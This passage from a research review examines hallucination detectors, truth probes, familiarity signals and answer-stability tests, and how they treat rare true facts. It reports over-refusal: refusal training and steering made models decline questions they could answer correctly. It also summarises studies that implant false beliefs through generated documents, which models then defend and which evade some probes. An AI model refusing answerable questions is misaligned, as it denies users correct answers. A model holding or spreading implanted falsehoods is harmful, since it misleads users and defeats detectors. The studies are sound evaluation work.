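In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov drew the stronger conclusion that models prefer truth because a set of unrelated errors takes more information to describe than a correct rule. The argument relied on the fact that training a model to predict text is mathematically equivalent to compressing the text. The main evidence was that the correct solution's success rate in one-to-one comparisons rose from 47% to 79% when the errors followed two wrong rules instead of one. On the new measure, the correct solution's share was 47.9% with one wrong rule and 47.8% with two. A second experiment varied the number of constants in a single wrong rule from 1 to 64, and the correct solution's share didn't rise with that number. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now treats compression only as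 the motivation for the work.

Whether the model can predict the error does seem to matter. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was 54.5% to 56.8% when the errors were random. It fell to between 43.1% and 44.7% when the last digit of a number in the problem determined the error. The correct solution still had more probability than the specific error used in training, so the drop doesn't mean the models had switched to the false answer. The lower share could also reflect less confidence in the correct solution. Not all consistent errors lowered the share this much. Under one rule that altered only the first multiplication in each solution, it was 55.6%.

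These results concern truths that a model can derive. The correct product of two numbers follows from a rule that thousands of other problems support, while nothing supports a random error. If one web page dates the first Hackergame to 2014 and another to 2011, no rule shows which date is right. The nine-point advantage for correct mathematics is no reason to expect a model to choose the right date.

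Krestnikov's test on Wikipedia comes somewhat closer to testing isolated facts. Half of the paragraphs were genuine, and the other half had consistent substitutions, such as "Japan" for every "France" and "Tokyo" for every "Paris". The models preferred the genuine version in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, which is close to chance. In the mathematical data, frequency easily outweighed correctness when the errors were consistent. Models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when false solutions made up 60% of the training data, and in 90% when they made up 80%. A model can therefore assign more probability to a falsehood that many pages repeat in the same form than to the truth, and a detector based on that probability wouldn't catch it.

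### How a model learns to separate true from false

A model's hidden states may differ between a true claim and a false one even when it gives both the same probability. In many models, researchers have found a truth direction, which is a line through the space of hidden states. True statements tend to lie toward one end and false ones toward the other. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer transformer to show how such a direction could form.

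Each training example pairs two subjects with an attribute each, such as France with Paris and Churchill with British. Usually both attributes are correct, but in a small share of examples both are random. Detecting a mismatch in the first pair can therefore improve the model's prediction of the second attribute. If 99% of the examples are true, the improvement is at most 0.08 bits per prediction, but this was enough for the model to learn to distinguish true examples from false ones.

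The account holds only if false statements tend to occur together in real text. As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues cite a collection of news articles in which two events from the same article were both labelled certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. This support is indirect because an article can truthfully report that an event didn't happen.

The mechanism works by cancellation. When the model reads "France", it adds the stored attribute, Paris, to its hidden state and subtracts the subject. When it then reads "Paris", it subtracts that attribute and adds back the subject it has stored for it. If the statement is true, the two contributions largely cancel. If the second word is "Rome", they don't, and the combined contribution $\zeta$ is larger:

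$$\|\zeta_{\text{false}}\|^2 - \|\zeta_{\text{true}}\|^2 = 2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the strength of the stored link from subject to attribute, and $\alpha_2$ is the strength of the link back. $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the strengths with which the model subtracts the subject and attribute it has just read. Normalization then rescales all hidden states to the same length, which turns the difference in size into a difference in direction that a linear probe can detect. The rescaling also makes the model more confident in its next answer after a true statement.

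In a version with 512 subjects, the model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of training examples, but a probe could separate true from false only after about 7,500. The separation appeared later when the data had fewer false examples, and didn't appear when it had none. Small transformers with feed-forward layers, trained on short English sentences, also memorized first and separated true from false later.

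All the subjects in the one-layer experiments appeared equally often, so they don't test rare facts directly. But the formula can be extended to a fact that the model has barely stored. Set $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_2$ to 1, and let the stored links in both directions have strength $s$, including the links for whatever wrong attribute appears in the false statement:

| Strength of stored links, $s$ | Size for a true statement | Size for a false statement |
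|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 2.02 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |

The sizes are squared lengths and equal $2(1-s)^2$ for true statements and $2+2s^2$ for false ones. A barely stored truth, at 1.62, is much closer to a falsehood about an equally obscure subject than to a well-known truth. A threshold of 1 would classify well-known facts correctly but would flag the barely stored truth as false. A threshold of 2 would separate truths from falsehoods in this idealized calculation, but even slight noise would make the obscure ones overlap.

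The same mechanism can miss falsehoods. In the small model, "true" means only that the statement matches what the model has stored. If a model had stored Chicago as Obama's birthplace, "Obama was born in Chicago" would produce the same cancellation as a true statement.

Large models fit this account only in part. Ravfogel and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from different points in its training. They measured how often it could complete a fact and how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true:

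| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Recall and separation improved together, without the sharp delay seen in the small model. The researchers suggest this is because training keeps exposing a real model to new facts. They found no evidence that normalization created the separation in Pythia. The separation emerged gradually across many layers, so large models may use a different mechanism. Their tests on Llama 3 8B do support the idea that models track whether a text is truthful. When two false sentences came before a question, the probability of the right answer was less than a quarter of what it was after two true sentences.

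More training doesn't always make a model better at telling what is true from what merely sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models example claims that were obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As training progressed, the models switched back and forth between judging by truth and judging by plausibility. A truth can be surprising without being rare, but a model that has barely stored a fact may have little except plausibility to judge it by.

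### Implanting falsehoods

If a truth direction reflects agreement with what a model has stored, a thoroughly stored falsehood should look true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models on false claims. For each claim, another language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

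The 24 claims fell into four groups. The first concerned events after the model's original training data ended (for example, that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025). The second contradicted reported events (for example, that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022). The third contained subtle technical errors, and the fourth contradicted basic knowledge (for example, that gravity follows an inverse cube law).

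The trained model usually kept asserting the false claims when questioned, except for some of the most implausible ones. The researchers told it that it had just trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The trained model sometimes cited invented details in support of the claim. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning made no consistent difference. The model trained on the inverse cube law was less consistent. It used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

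Slocum and colleagues then trained a standard truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions. The probe mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most implausible claims.

In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any linear probe could tell the difference. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 ordinary facts that needed no implanting. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the one left out. The probes detected most of the false claims, but missed every one about events after the original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. These claims contradicted little or nothing else that the model had learned. The same is true of isolated facts, so a false date for the first Hackergame might be just as hard to detect if the model had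 stored it well.

Even the successful detections may not show that the model represented those claims as false. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe partly detected how unusual a text seemed. Including true implanted claims controls for some of this, but perhaps not all. The experiment also risks being circular. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers check whether an implanted claim has taken hold with essentially the same methods they would use to check any other belief, so they can't take success for granted. Each implanted claim also appeared in thousands of documents, so the experiment is much better evidence about confident falsehoods than about rare truths that a model has barely stored.

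Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a different internal test on Qwen3-8B. They translated hidden states from the middle layers into words with a tool called a Jacobian lens, then measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. These words appeared strongly when the original model read a false claim. In a model trained on that claim, they appeared no more strongly than for a true fact, although the model still reacted to other false claims.

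In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on thousands of false claims, each placed in a special tag before a document that supported it. Even a new false claim in the tag then produced almost no internal sign of falsehood. Yet this model gave up such claims more easily under questioning than models trained on one claim each. So a model may not hold a claim firmly even when it shows no internal sign that the claim is false.

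Implanting a single falsehood can also make a model worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, then compared the average probability the models gave to "real" for real things and for invented ones. The model trained on tagged claims kept most of the original model's gap between the two averages, but training on a single false claim narrowed it. A detector that relies on a familiarity signal could become less reliable after such training, even on subjects unrelated to the implanted claim.

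### Falsehoods learned from a model's own reasoning

Ordinary training can unintentionally teach a model falsehoods. Current models often write out their reasoning before answering, and developers improve them with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, rewarding a correct answer also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning that led to it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models retain these statements.

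They trained six open models on questions about general trivia or a collection of articles and stories. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false claim. For each claim they tracked, they wrote a multiple-choice question with the false claim and three other wrong answers as options. They compared how often the model chose its own false claim before and after the training step that rewarded it. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false claims from questions the models never trained on. This before-and-after comparison differs from Feldman's memorization score, which compares models trained with and without an example.

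When a model proposed a false claim, rejected it and then reached the correct answer, it retained the claim about as strongly as one it had never corrected. This effect persisted through a second round of training, and a standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model reduced it by only about half a point.

The models also became less likely to reject their false claims. When the researchers replaced one of the options with "None of the above", the models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after the reward than before. A model that chooses a false claim from a list wouldn't necessarily generate it unprompted, but the models also became more likely to generate the claim in response to the original question.

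The effect was generally strongest on harder questions, possibly because of how the training method sets rewards. The method samples several responses to each question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight responses is correct, it gets a score of about 2.6. If six are correct, each gets about 0.6. Training therefore reinforces the reasoning behind a lucky answer to the harder question more than four times as strongly as the reasoning behind a correct answer to the easier one.

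Atmakuru and Goyal measured difficulty by how often the model answered correctly, and didn't check how common the facts were. But models tend to do worse on rare facts, so this kind of training may store more falsehoods about obscure subjects than about familiar ones. The model would then have stored some support for a claim that began as a guess, and a detector that looks for missing knowledge or unstable answers would be less likely to catch it.

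## What the hidden states of existing models separate

Researchers who don't retrain or edit a model can only ask it questions with known answers and compare its hidden states for right and wrong answers. Cheang and colleagues suspected that this comparison mixes two kinds of error. They sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject of the question, then tested how well detectors caught each kind.

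### Sorting answers by their dependence on the subject

The test used 12,293 facts from Wikidata about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, completed sentences such as "The birth date of [person] is" and was right 3,506 times, or 29%.

The researchers then blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name. The model had to finish the sentence with little information about the person, and its probabilities for the next token shifted. They measured the shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities with the name, $P$, and without it, $Q$, to their average, $M$:

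$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Suppose the model is choosing between two years. If blocking the name changes their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If it changes them from 30% and 70% to 25% and 75%, as might happen with a guess, the divergence is 0.002 bits.

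The cut-off was the average divergence for correct answers. The 1,406 wrong answers above it counted as associated hallucinations, and the 7,381 below it as unassociated ones. Mistral-7B produced a similar split.

The hidden states of associated hallucinations looked much like those of correct answers. In both groups, the hidden states at the final position varied widely from person to person, and their average cosine similarity had fallen to about 0.2 by layer 25. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.) For unassociated hallucinations, the average was still about 0.5. If the model has no information about a person, its hidden state mostly reflects the wording of the question, which is the same for everyone.

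### How well detectors caught each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues trained detectors to distinguish 1,000 correct answers from 1,000 wrong answers of one kind, then tested them on 200 new answers from each group. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B:

| What the detector used | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the final position | 0.93 | 0.69 |
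| Hidden state at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the final position to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The detector based on page views had no access to the model or its answer, yet it caught unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the best probe. The probes may therefore have detected mostly familiarity. The table doesn't prove this, because a probe that detected truth would also give better scores to answers about popular people, since the model is right about them more often. Settling this would require comparing right and wrong answers about equally popular people.

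Page views and answer probability were no better than guessing at separating associated hallucinations from correct answers. The best probe did a little better. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 60% of the associated hallucinations but also wrongly flagged 32% of the correct answers. At the same threshold, the probe for unassociated hallucinations caught 87% of them and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the correct answers.

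In practice, a detector has to handle both kinds of error. When researchers trained one on a mixture of the two, its AUROC for unassociated hallucinations fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

### What the labels decide in advance

The sorting method guarantees part of this result. Unassociated hallucinations are by definition answers that change little when the model can't use the name, so attention to the name should separate them from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and, as a check, corrupted the hidden states at the name or at the final position. Associated hallucinations again behaved like correct answers. The check isn't fully independent, because all of these interventions disrupt the same route from the name to the answer.

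The cut-off is the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it. If they had been wrong, they would have counted as unassociated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues kept all the correct answers in one group. Splitting them at the same cut-off would have shown whether a truth that depends only weakly on the name looks like a guess, which is the comparison that matters most for rare facts.

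The poor results for associated hallucinations are harder to attribute to the labels. The selected wrong answers depend heavily on the name, as correct answers do, but the selection doesn't remove other differences between them. If the hidden states had contained a strong signal of truth separate from recall, a probe trained on 2,000 examples could have used it. But that probe read only the last layer, and other layers may contain more information.

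An answer can also depend on a name without any stored knowledge of the person. For example, a model could guess a father's surname by copying the child's. If this had happened often, the associated group would have included many answers about obscure people, but only 1% of answers about the least popular people fell into it.

Strong associations also mislead newer models, even when they have the relevant knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models with descriptions that fitted two similar scientists until an added fact ruled one out. For example, a description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein until it adds that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer "Einstein" because he is so strongly associated with relativity. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek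 models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% in one version of the test. In many of the cases where a model made an error, it answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. The test examined only the models' answers, so a probe might still have found signs of the right answer in the hidden states.

### Correct answers about obscure people

Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by page views. In the least popular group, the model was rarely right, and nearly all of its errors were guesses:

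| Kind of answer | Least popular people | Most popular people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 94% | 34% |

Truths and associated hallucinations therefore overlap mainly in answers about popular people. This overlap explains why detectors miss errors, but it is little evidence of whether they flag rare truths. For the least popular people, a detector that flagged every answer would be right 95% of the time, but it would reject every correct answer the model gave.

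Cheang and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate for correct answers about the least popular people, and it can't be worked out from the overall rate of 7.5%. If the three groups are equal in size, about 6% of all correct answers concern these people. The overall rate would be about 7.5% whether a detector flagged all of those answers and 2% of the other correct ones, or 7.5% of the correct answers in each group.

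### Training a model to refuse

A developer could train the model to decline questions instead of attaching a detector. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, replacing each with a refusal, and on 1,000 unchanged correct answers. The model then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

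A model trained on associated hallucinations refused only 33% of new questions of that kind, and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations. The researchers attribute this to the variety of hidden states behind associated hallucinations. Guesses about unknown people have similar hidden states, so a model can learn to refuse them as a group, but the hidden states behind wrong answers about Obama and about Einstein have much less in common.

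The loss of correct answers was much larger than the probe's false alarm rate of 7.5%. If the popularity groups are equal in size, losing every correct answer about the least popular people would account for only about a fifth of the loss. Learning to refuse must therefore have made the model lose correct answers about better-known people too.

### Features that respond to known names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for the familiarity signal directly, using sparse autoencoders to find directions in hidden states that indicate whether a model recognizes a name, such as an athlete's or a film's. By changing the hidden states along these directions, the researchers could make a model refuse questions about people it recognized, or invent details about people it would otherwise have refused to discuss. They found the directions in a base model, and the same directions controlled refusals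 in the chat version, so chat training had apparently adapted an existing mechanism for refusal.

These directions also disrupt the attention that normally carries a name's stored attributes to the final position, so a model might fail to retrieve a fact stored in its weights if a rare name triggers the "unknown" signal. This could be one reason Gemini-3-Pro often couldn't recall rare facts even though it had stored most of them, but the connection is speculative.

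Anthropic found a related mechanism by tracing circuits, the chains of features that lead from a question to an answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports that this work identified circuits that produce refusals by default and "known answer" features that cause hallucinations when they misfire. A familiar name could activate these features even if the model hasn't learned the fact in question.

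### Famous, obscure and invented names

Detectors are usually tested on right and wrong answers, which makes it hard to tell how they treat names that are real but obscure. Brzezinka tested such names as a separate group on four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real names and 42 invented names in each category. Robert Lewandowski, for example, is a famous footballer, while "Roman Lewandowicz" is the kind of name Brzezinka made up.

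The model read a question such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence." Brzezinka examined its internal activity at the last token of the question, before it had written any of its answer. Besides training probes, Brzezinka calculated how concentrated the activity was in one layer's feed-forward part. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$, then

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{concentration} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

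The concentration is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity, and 0.001 if 1,000 neurons share it equally. This measure needs no labeled examples, apart from those used to choose the best layer. Brzezinka also calculated the entropy of the $p_i$ and reported whichever of the two measures worked better. The AUROCs for athletes, across the four models, were:

| Comparison | Concentration or entropy | Trained probe |
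|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented names | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Famous and obscure real names | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure real and invented names | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |

In all four categories, concentration or entropy separated famous names from obscure real ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. The models' activity therefore separated obscure real names from famous ones about as clearly as it separated invented names from famous ones.

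Obscure and invented names were harder to tell apart, but still partly distinguishable. The lowest figure, 0.70, could be due to chance. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels in a comparison of the same size and again picked the best layer, about one shuffle in twenty reached 0.70. The trained probes scored clearly above chance. They may have detected partial familiarity with the real people, or something about how the invented names were spelled. Brzezinka concludes that the signal is suitable for deciding when to look something up, but not whether an obscure person exists.

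The obscure names don't quite represent the rare facts this report is about, because Brzezinka chose people and places that the models almost certainly couldn't describe. If a detector flags a model's answer about such a person, the flag is probably right. The test has no group for the harder case, obscure people about whom the model has stored a fact.

### Recognizing a name without knowing the facts

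Familiarity is also a weak sign that an answer is true. The smallest Bielik model separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, but none of its descriptions of the 42 famous athletes were correct on every one of five attempts. The three larger models described 2, 10 and 19 of the athletes correctly every time. A more lenient standard, which allowed omissions and answers cut off by the length limit, raised the four counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33.

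No measure reliably separated right from wrong answers about the famous athletes. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the largest model, but the wrong-answer group had only nine athletes, and results for the other models were inconsistent. A familiarity detector can flag a biography of "Roman Lewandowicz", but it can't reliably catch an invented world championship in a biography of Robert Lewandowski.

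The Bielik models hardly ever acted on the signal. They refused 2 of 2,520 requests about athletes, even though a third of the names were invented. Google's Gemma-4-12B, given the same questions, refused at least as consistently for obscure athletes as for invented ones. It refused in all five attempts for 28 of 42 obscure athletes, 24 of 42 invented ones and 7 of 42 famous ones.

### Familiarity as a matter of degree

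*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a larger study, tested twelve models from four families. Instead of famous and obscure groups, it used 1,200 real Polish names spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, along with 240 invented names. A probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 in the largest model from each family. A classifier that used only letter patterns reached 0.79, so spelling alone partly distinguishes real names from invented ones.

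In models with extensive Polish training, the probe's score rose with page views. The average correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57, where 1 would mean the scores ranked the names exactly by popularity. For the Gemma and Qwen models, it was at most 0.11. Exposure to Polish text probably explains the difference, because further training on Polish raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. Brzezinka cites earlier evidence that linear patterns in hidden states track how often terms occur in the training data, including a 2025 paper by Jack Merullo and others, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*.

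In Gemma and Qwen, the probes separated real names from invented ones, but their scores for real names correlated only weakly with popularity. Obscurity alone therefore didn't make a real name look invented in those models, although spelling may have contributed to the result.

Brzezinka also tested whether familiarity predicts wrong answers about real names, and found an AUROC of 0.76 for Bielik-11B. Familiarity still helped to predict errors after Brzezinka controlled for Wikipedia page views and category, so the probe detected more than page views, though it may simply have been a better measure of what the model read in training. The AUROC covers all real names together. Bielik-11B was right in about 6% of its answers about the least-viewed tenth of names, and the overall AUROC doesn't show how many of those correct answers a detector would reject. Brzezinka warns that a system that withholds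 answers about unfamiliar names will do so more often for obscure people and places.

An intervention on Gemma-4-12B shows that familiarity can strongly affect refusals. Brzezinka calculated the difference between the model's average hidden states for famous athletes and for obscure or invented ones, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference in one layer while the model answered. Shifting famous athletes toward "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate from 24% to 100%. Shifting obscure and invented athletes toward "familiar" lowered it from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people it knew nothing about. The shift changed only whether the model answered and gave it no new facts. Because the intervention altered the hidden states throughout the answer, it doesn't prove that the model normally uses familiarity to decide whether to answer. If the model does, it will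 sometimes refuse to state rare facts that it could have recalled.

### Evidence of more than familiarity

Some probes perform better than we would expect if they detected only familiar names. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. They prompted models to write about subjects including scientific topics, famous people and landmark court cases. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date or citation and labeled it supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information.

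The probe calculates a probability of hallucination for every token as the model writes:

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state at token $i$, $w$ and $b$ are the probe's learned weights and constant, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. An item's score is the highest value among its tokens, because a single token, such as the last digits of a year, can make the item false.

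For Llama-3.3-70B, this simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. Adding LoRA raised this to 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among repeated answers. The probe with LoRA did equally well on medical answers, which weren't in its training data. It also detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.88. These problems contain few names, so familiarity with names can't explain that result. The probe may have learned to detect a more general kind of uncertainty, or to recognize hard problems.

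The labels may be wrong for rare truths. Obeso and colleagues counted items with insufficient information as hallucinated. If the web search failed to find a real but obscure court case, the probe would be trained to flag the case and scored as correct for doing so. In one check of the labeling system, the researchers inserted errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. The system caught 81% of the errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

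A probe attached to one model could check text written by another, usually with little loss of accuracy. But all the probes did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that this text includes true statements that a smaller model lacks the information to verify. If so, these probes raise false alarms about truths unfamiliar to the model they are attached to.

The best probe detected 72% of the hallucinated items in long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, with a false alarm rate of 10%. The researchers also stopped the model whenever the probe's score for a token crossed a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the unmonitored model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Monitoring made the remaining answers more accurate, but about half of the correct answers were lost when hallucinations were meaningfully reduced. That loss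 is an average over all questions, so it could be larger for obscure subjects.

### Comparing answers to the same question

*Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, provides better evidence that hidden states contain more than familiarity. Its probe ranked different answers to the same question, and did so better than output probabilities. When the answers are two candidate spouses for the same person, that person's familiarity can't favor either one. The hidden states must therefore contain some information about the link between a subject and a particular answer.

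This doesn't contradict Cheang and colleagues' AUROC of 0.69. They compared answers about different people and selected errors that depended strongly on the person's name. Gekhman and colleagues didn't restrict their wrong answers this way, so many of those answers may have been easier to reject.

Experiments with numerical answers suggest that comparing answers to the same question can make a large difference. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, wrote right and wrong answers to questions that involved multiplying whole numbers, dating historical events and counting how often a word appears in a list. They fed these answers to Llama 3.1 8B and calculated statistics that other researchers had proposed as signs of hallucination. One, the hidden score, measures how spread out a text's hidden states are.

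For the largest errors, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.92 in multiplication, 0.69 in history and 0.53 in counting. When the researchers combined the three, the AUROC was 0.57. The score differed more between kinds of question than between right and wrong answers, so no single threshold worked for all three.

To correct for this, Yeats and colleagues created six altered versions of each answer by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 5. They then calculated how far the original answer's score $f$ was from the average of the altered ones, $\mu$, in units of their spread:

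$$f^* = \frac{f-\mu}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}(f_i-\mu)^2}}$$

This raised the AUROC for the smallest errors, across all three kinds of question, from 0.56 to 0.96.

The same approach could in principle reduce false alarms on rare facts. To check whether the first Hackergame took place in 2014, a detector would compare the score for that year with the scores for 2013, 2015 and other nearby years. The contest's obscurity would affect all the scores about equally, so it wouldn't count against the true date. But the true date would stand out only if the model had stored it reasonably well. If the model had stored 2011 instead, that false date would stand out. Names would be harder to check than numbers, because someone would have to choose plausible alternatives.

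### Unfamiliar wording

Truth probes can also fail on facts that the model knows, if the wording is unusual. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, rewrote true and false statements in several ways. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the results were to a model by their perplexity:

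$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

$N$ is the number of tokens, and each $P$ is the probability the model gave to the next token $u_i$. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

On simple statements in their original wording, truth probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as the perplexity of altered versions rose, and the researchers found the same pattern on three other datasets and in other model families. They trained and tested new probes on the altered statements, so the decline shows that the hidden states themselves separated true from false less well, not just that an old probe failed on new wording. The decline was about as steep for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form,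 so it affected facts that the model could produce.

The obscure names in rare facts tend to raise perplexity, but Haller and colleagues' comparison of academic topics suggests that higher perplexity doesn't always mean a more fragile truth signal. When the wording changed, the signal held up well for electrical engineering, which had high perplexity from the start, but deteriorated sharply for US history, which had lower perplexity. Translation also weakened the signal considerably without measurably raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity, as measured by perplexity, can't fully explain the decline.

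However, an average over a whole topic can't show how well a model separates the rare facts in that topic from falsehoods. US history, for example, is well covered but still includes many facts found on only one web page.

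## Whether unstable answers are false answers

Probes need access to a model's hidden states, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. But anyone can ask a model the same question ten times and see whether the answer changes. Stability-based detectors flag answers that change, on the assumption that a model will keep giving the same answer if it has learned the fact. They raise false alarms if true answers vary, and they miss errors if a model repeats a falsehood every time.

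### Counting answers and grouping them by meaning

A model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated, so its answer can differ from one attempt to the next. A simple way to measure this variation, called self-consistency, is to sample several answers and calculate the share that match the most common one. Researchers first used the method to improve answers, by keeping the most common one.

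Differences in wording complicate the count. Suppose a model gives these ten answers when someone asks what year the first Hackergame took place:

| Answer | Times given |
|---|---|
| "2014" | 4 |
| "It started in 2014" | 2 |
| "The first contest was in 2014" | 1 |
| "2015" | 2 |
| "2011" | 1 |

The most common wording has a share of only 40%, but 70% of the answers name the same year. Semantic entropy therefore groups answers by meaning. A second model compares the answers in pairs and judges whether each implies the other. If so, they go into the same group. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, then

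$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

The three groups here have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 1.16 bits. Treating every wording as a separate answer would have given 2.12 bits. The result is 0 if all ten answers agree and 3.32 bits if all ten differ. (Another version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it.)

A detector with a threshold of 1 bit would flag this question, although the most common answer is right. It would pass "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace if a model gave that answer ten times out of ten.

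Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) designed the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to catch what they call confabulations, which are false answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data. The method needs no labeled examples.

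### Correct answers that give way

How stable an answer looks depends heavily on the test. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 factual questions that one model, Qwen3-30B, had answered correctly in all 30 samples. They then asked each question again after showing the model fake answers from other AI agents, all giving the same plausible but wrong response. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when the fake answers named Palis.

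Self-consistency would have passed all 995 correct answers. A detector that required the model to keep its answer under unanimous disagreement would have wrongly flagged about two-thirds of them. It might have flagged an even larger share of false answers, but the experiment didn't include any. A model that learned a fact from a single web page may also be right to defer to several sources that all contradict it, so changing its answer doesn't prove that it never learned the fact. In a related test, adding one agent with the right answer to five with the wrong one raised accuracy markedly.

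Xu and colleagues wanted to predict which correct answers would hold up. For each of 2,000 questions, they had another language model write questions about related facts, about eight on average, which automated checks and three experts then screened. One target question asked where in Waldo County, Maine, a certain railroad began. The answer is Belfast, and a neighbor question asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County. One model always answered the target question correctly but got the neighbor question wrong. The score combines the two kinds of question:

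$$S = \hat{p}_{\text{target}} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}_i\right)^{1/m}$$

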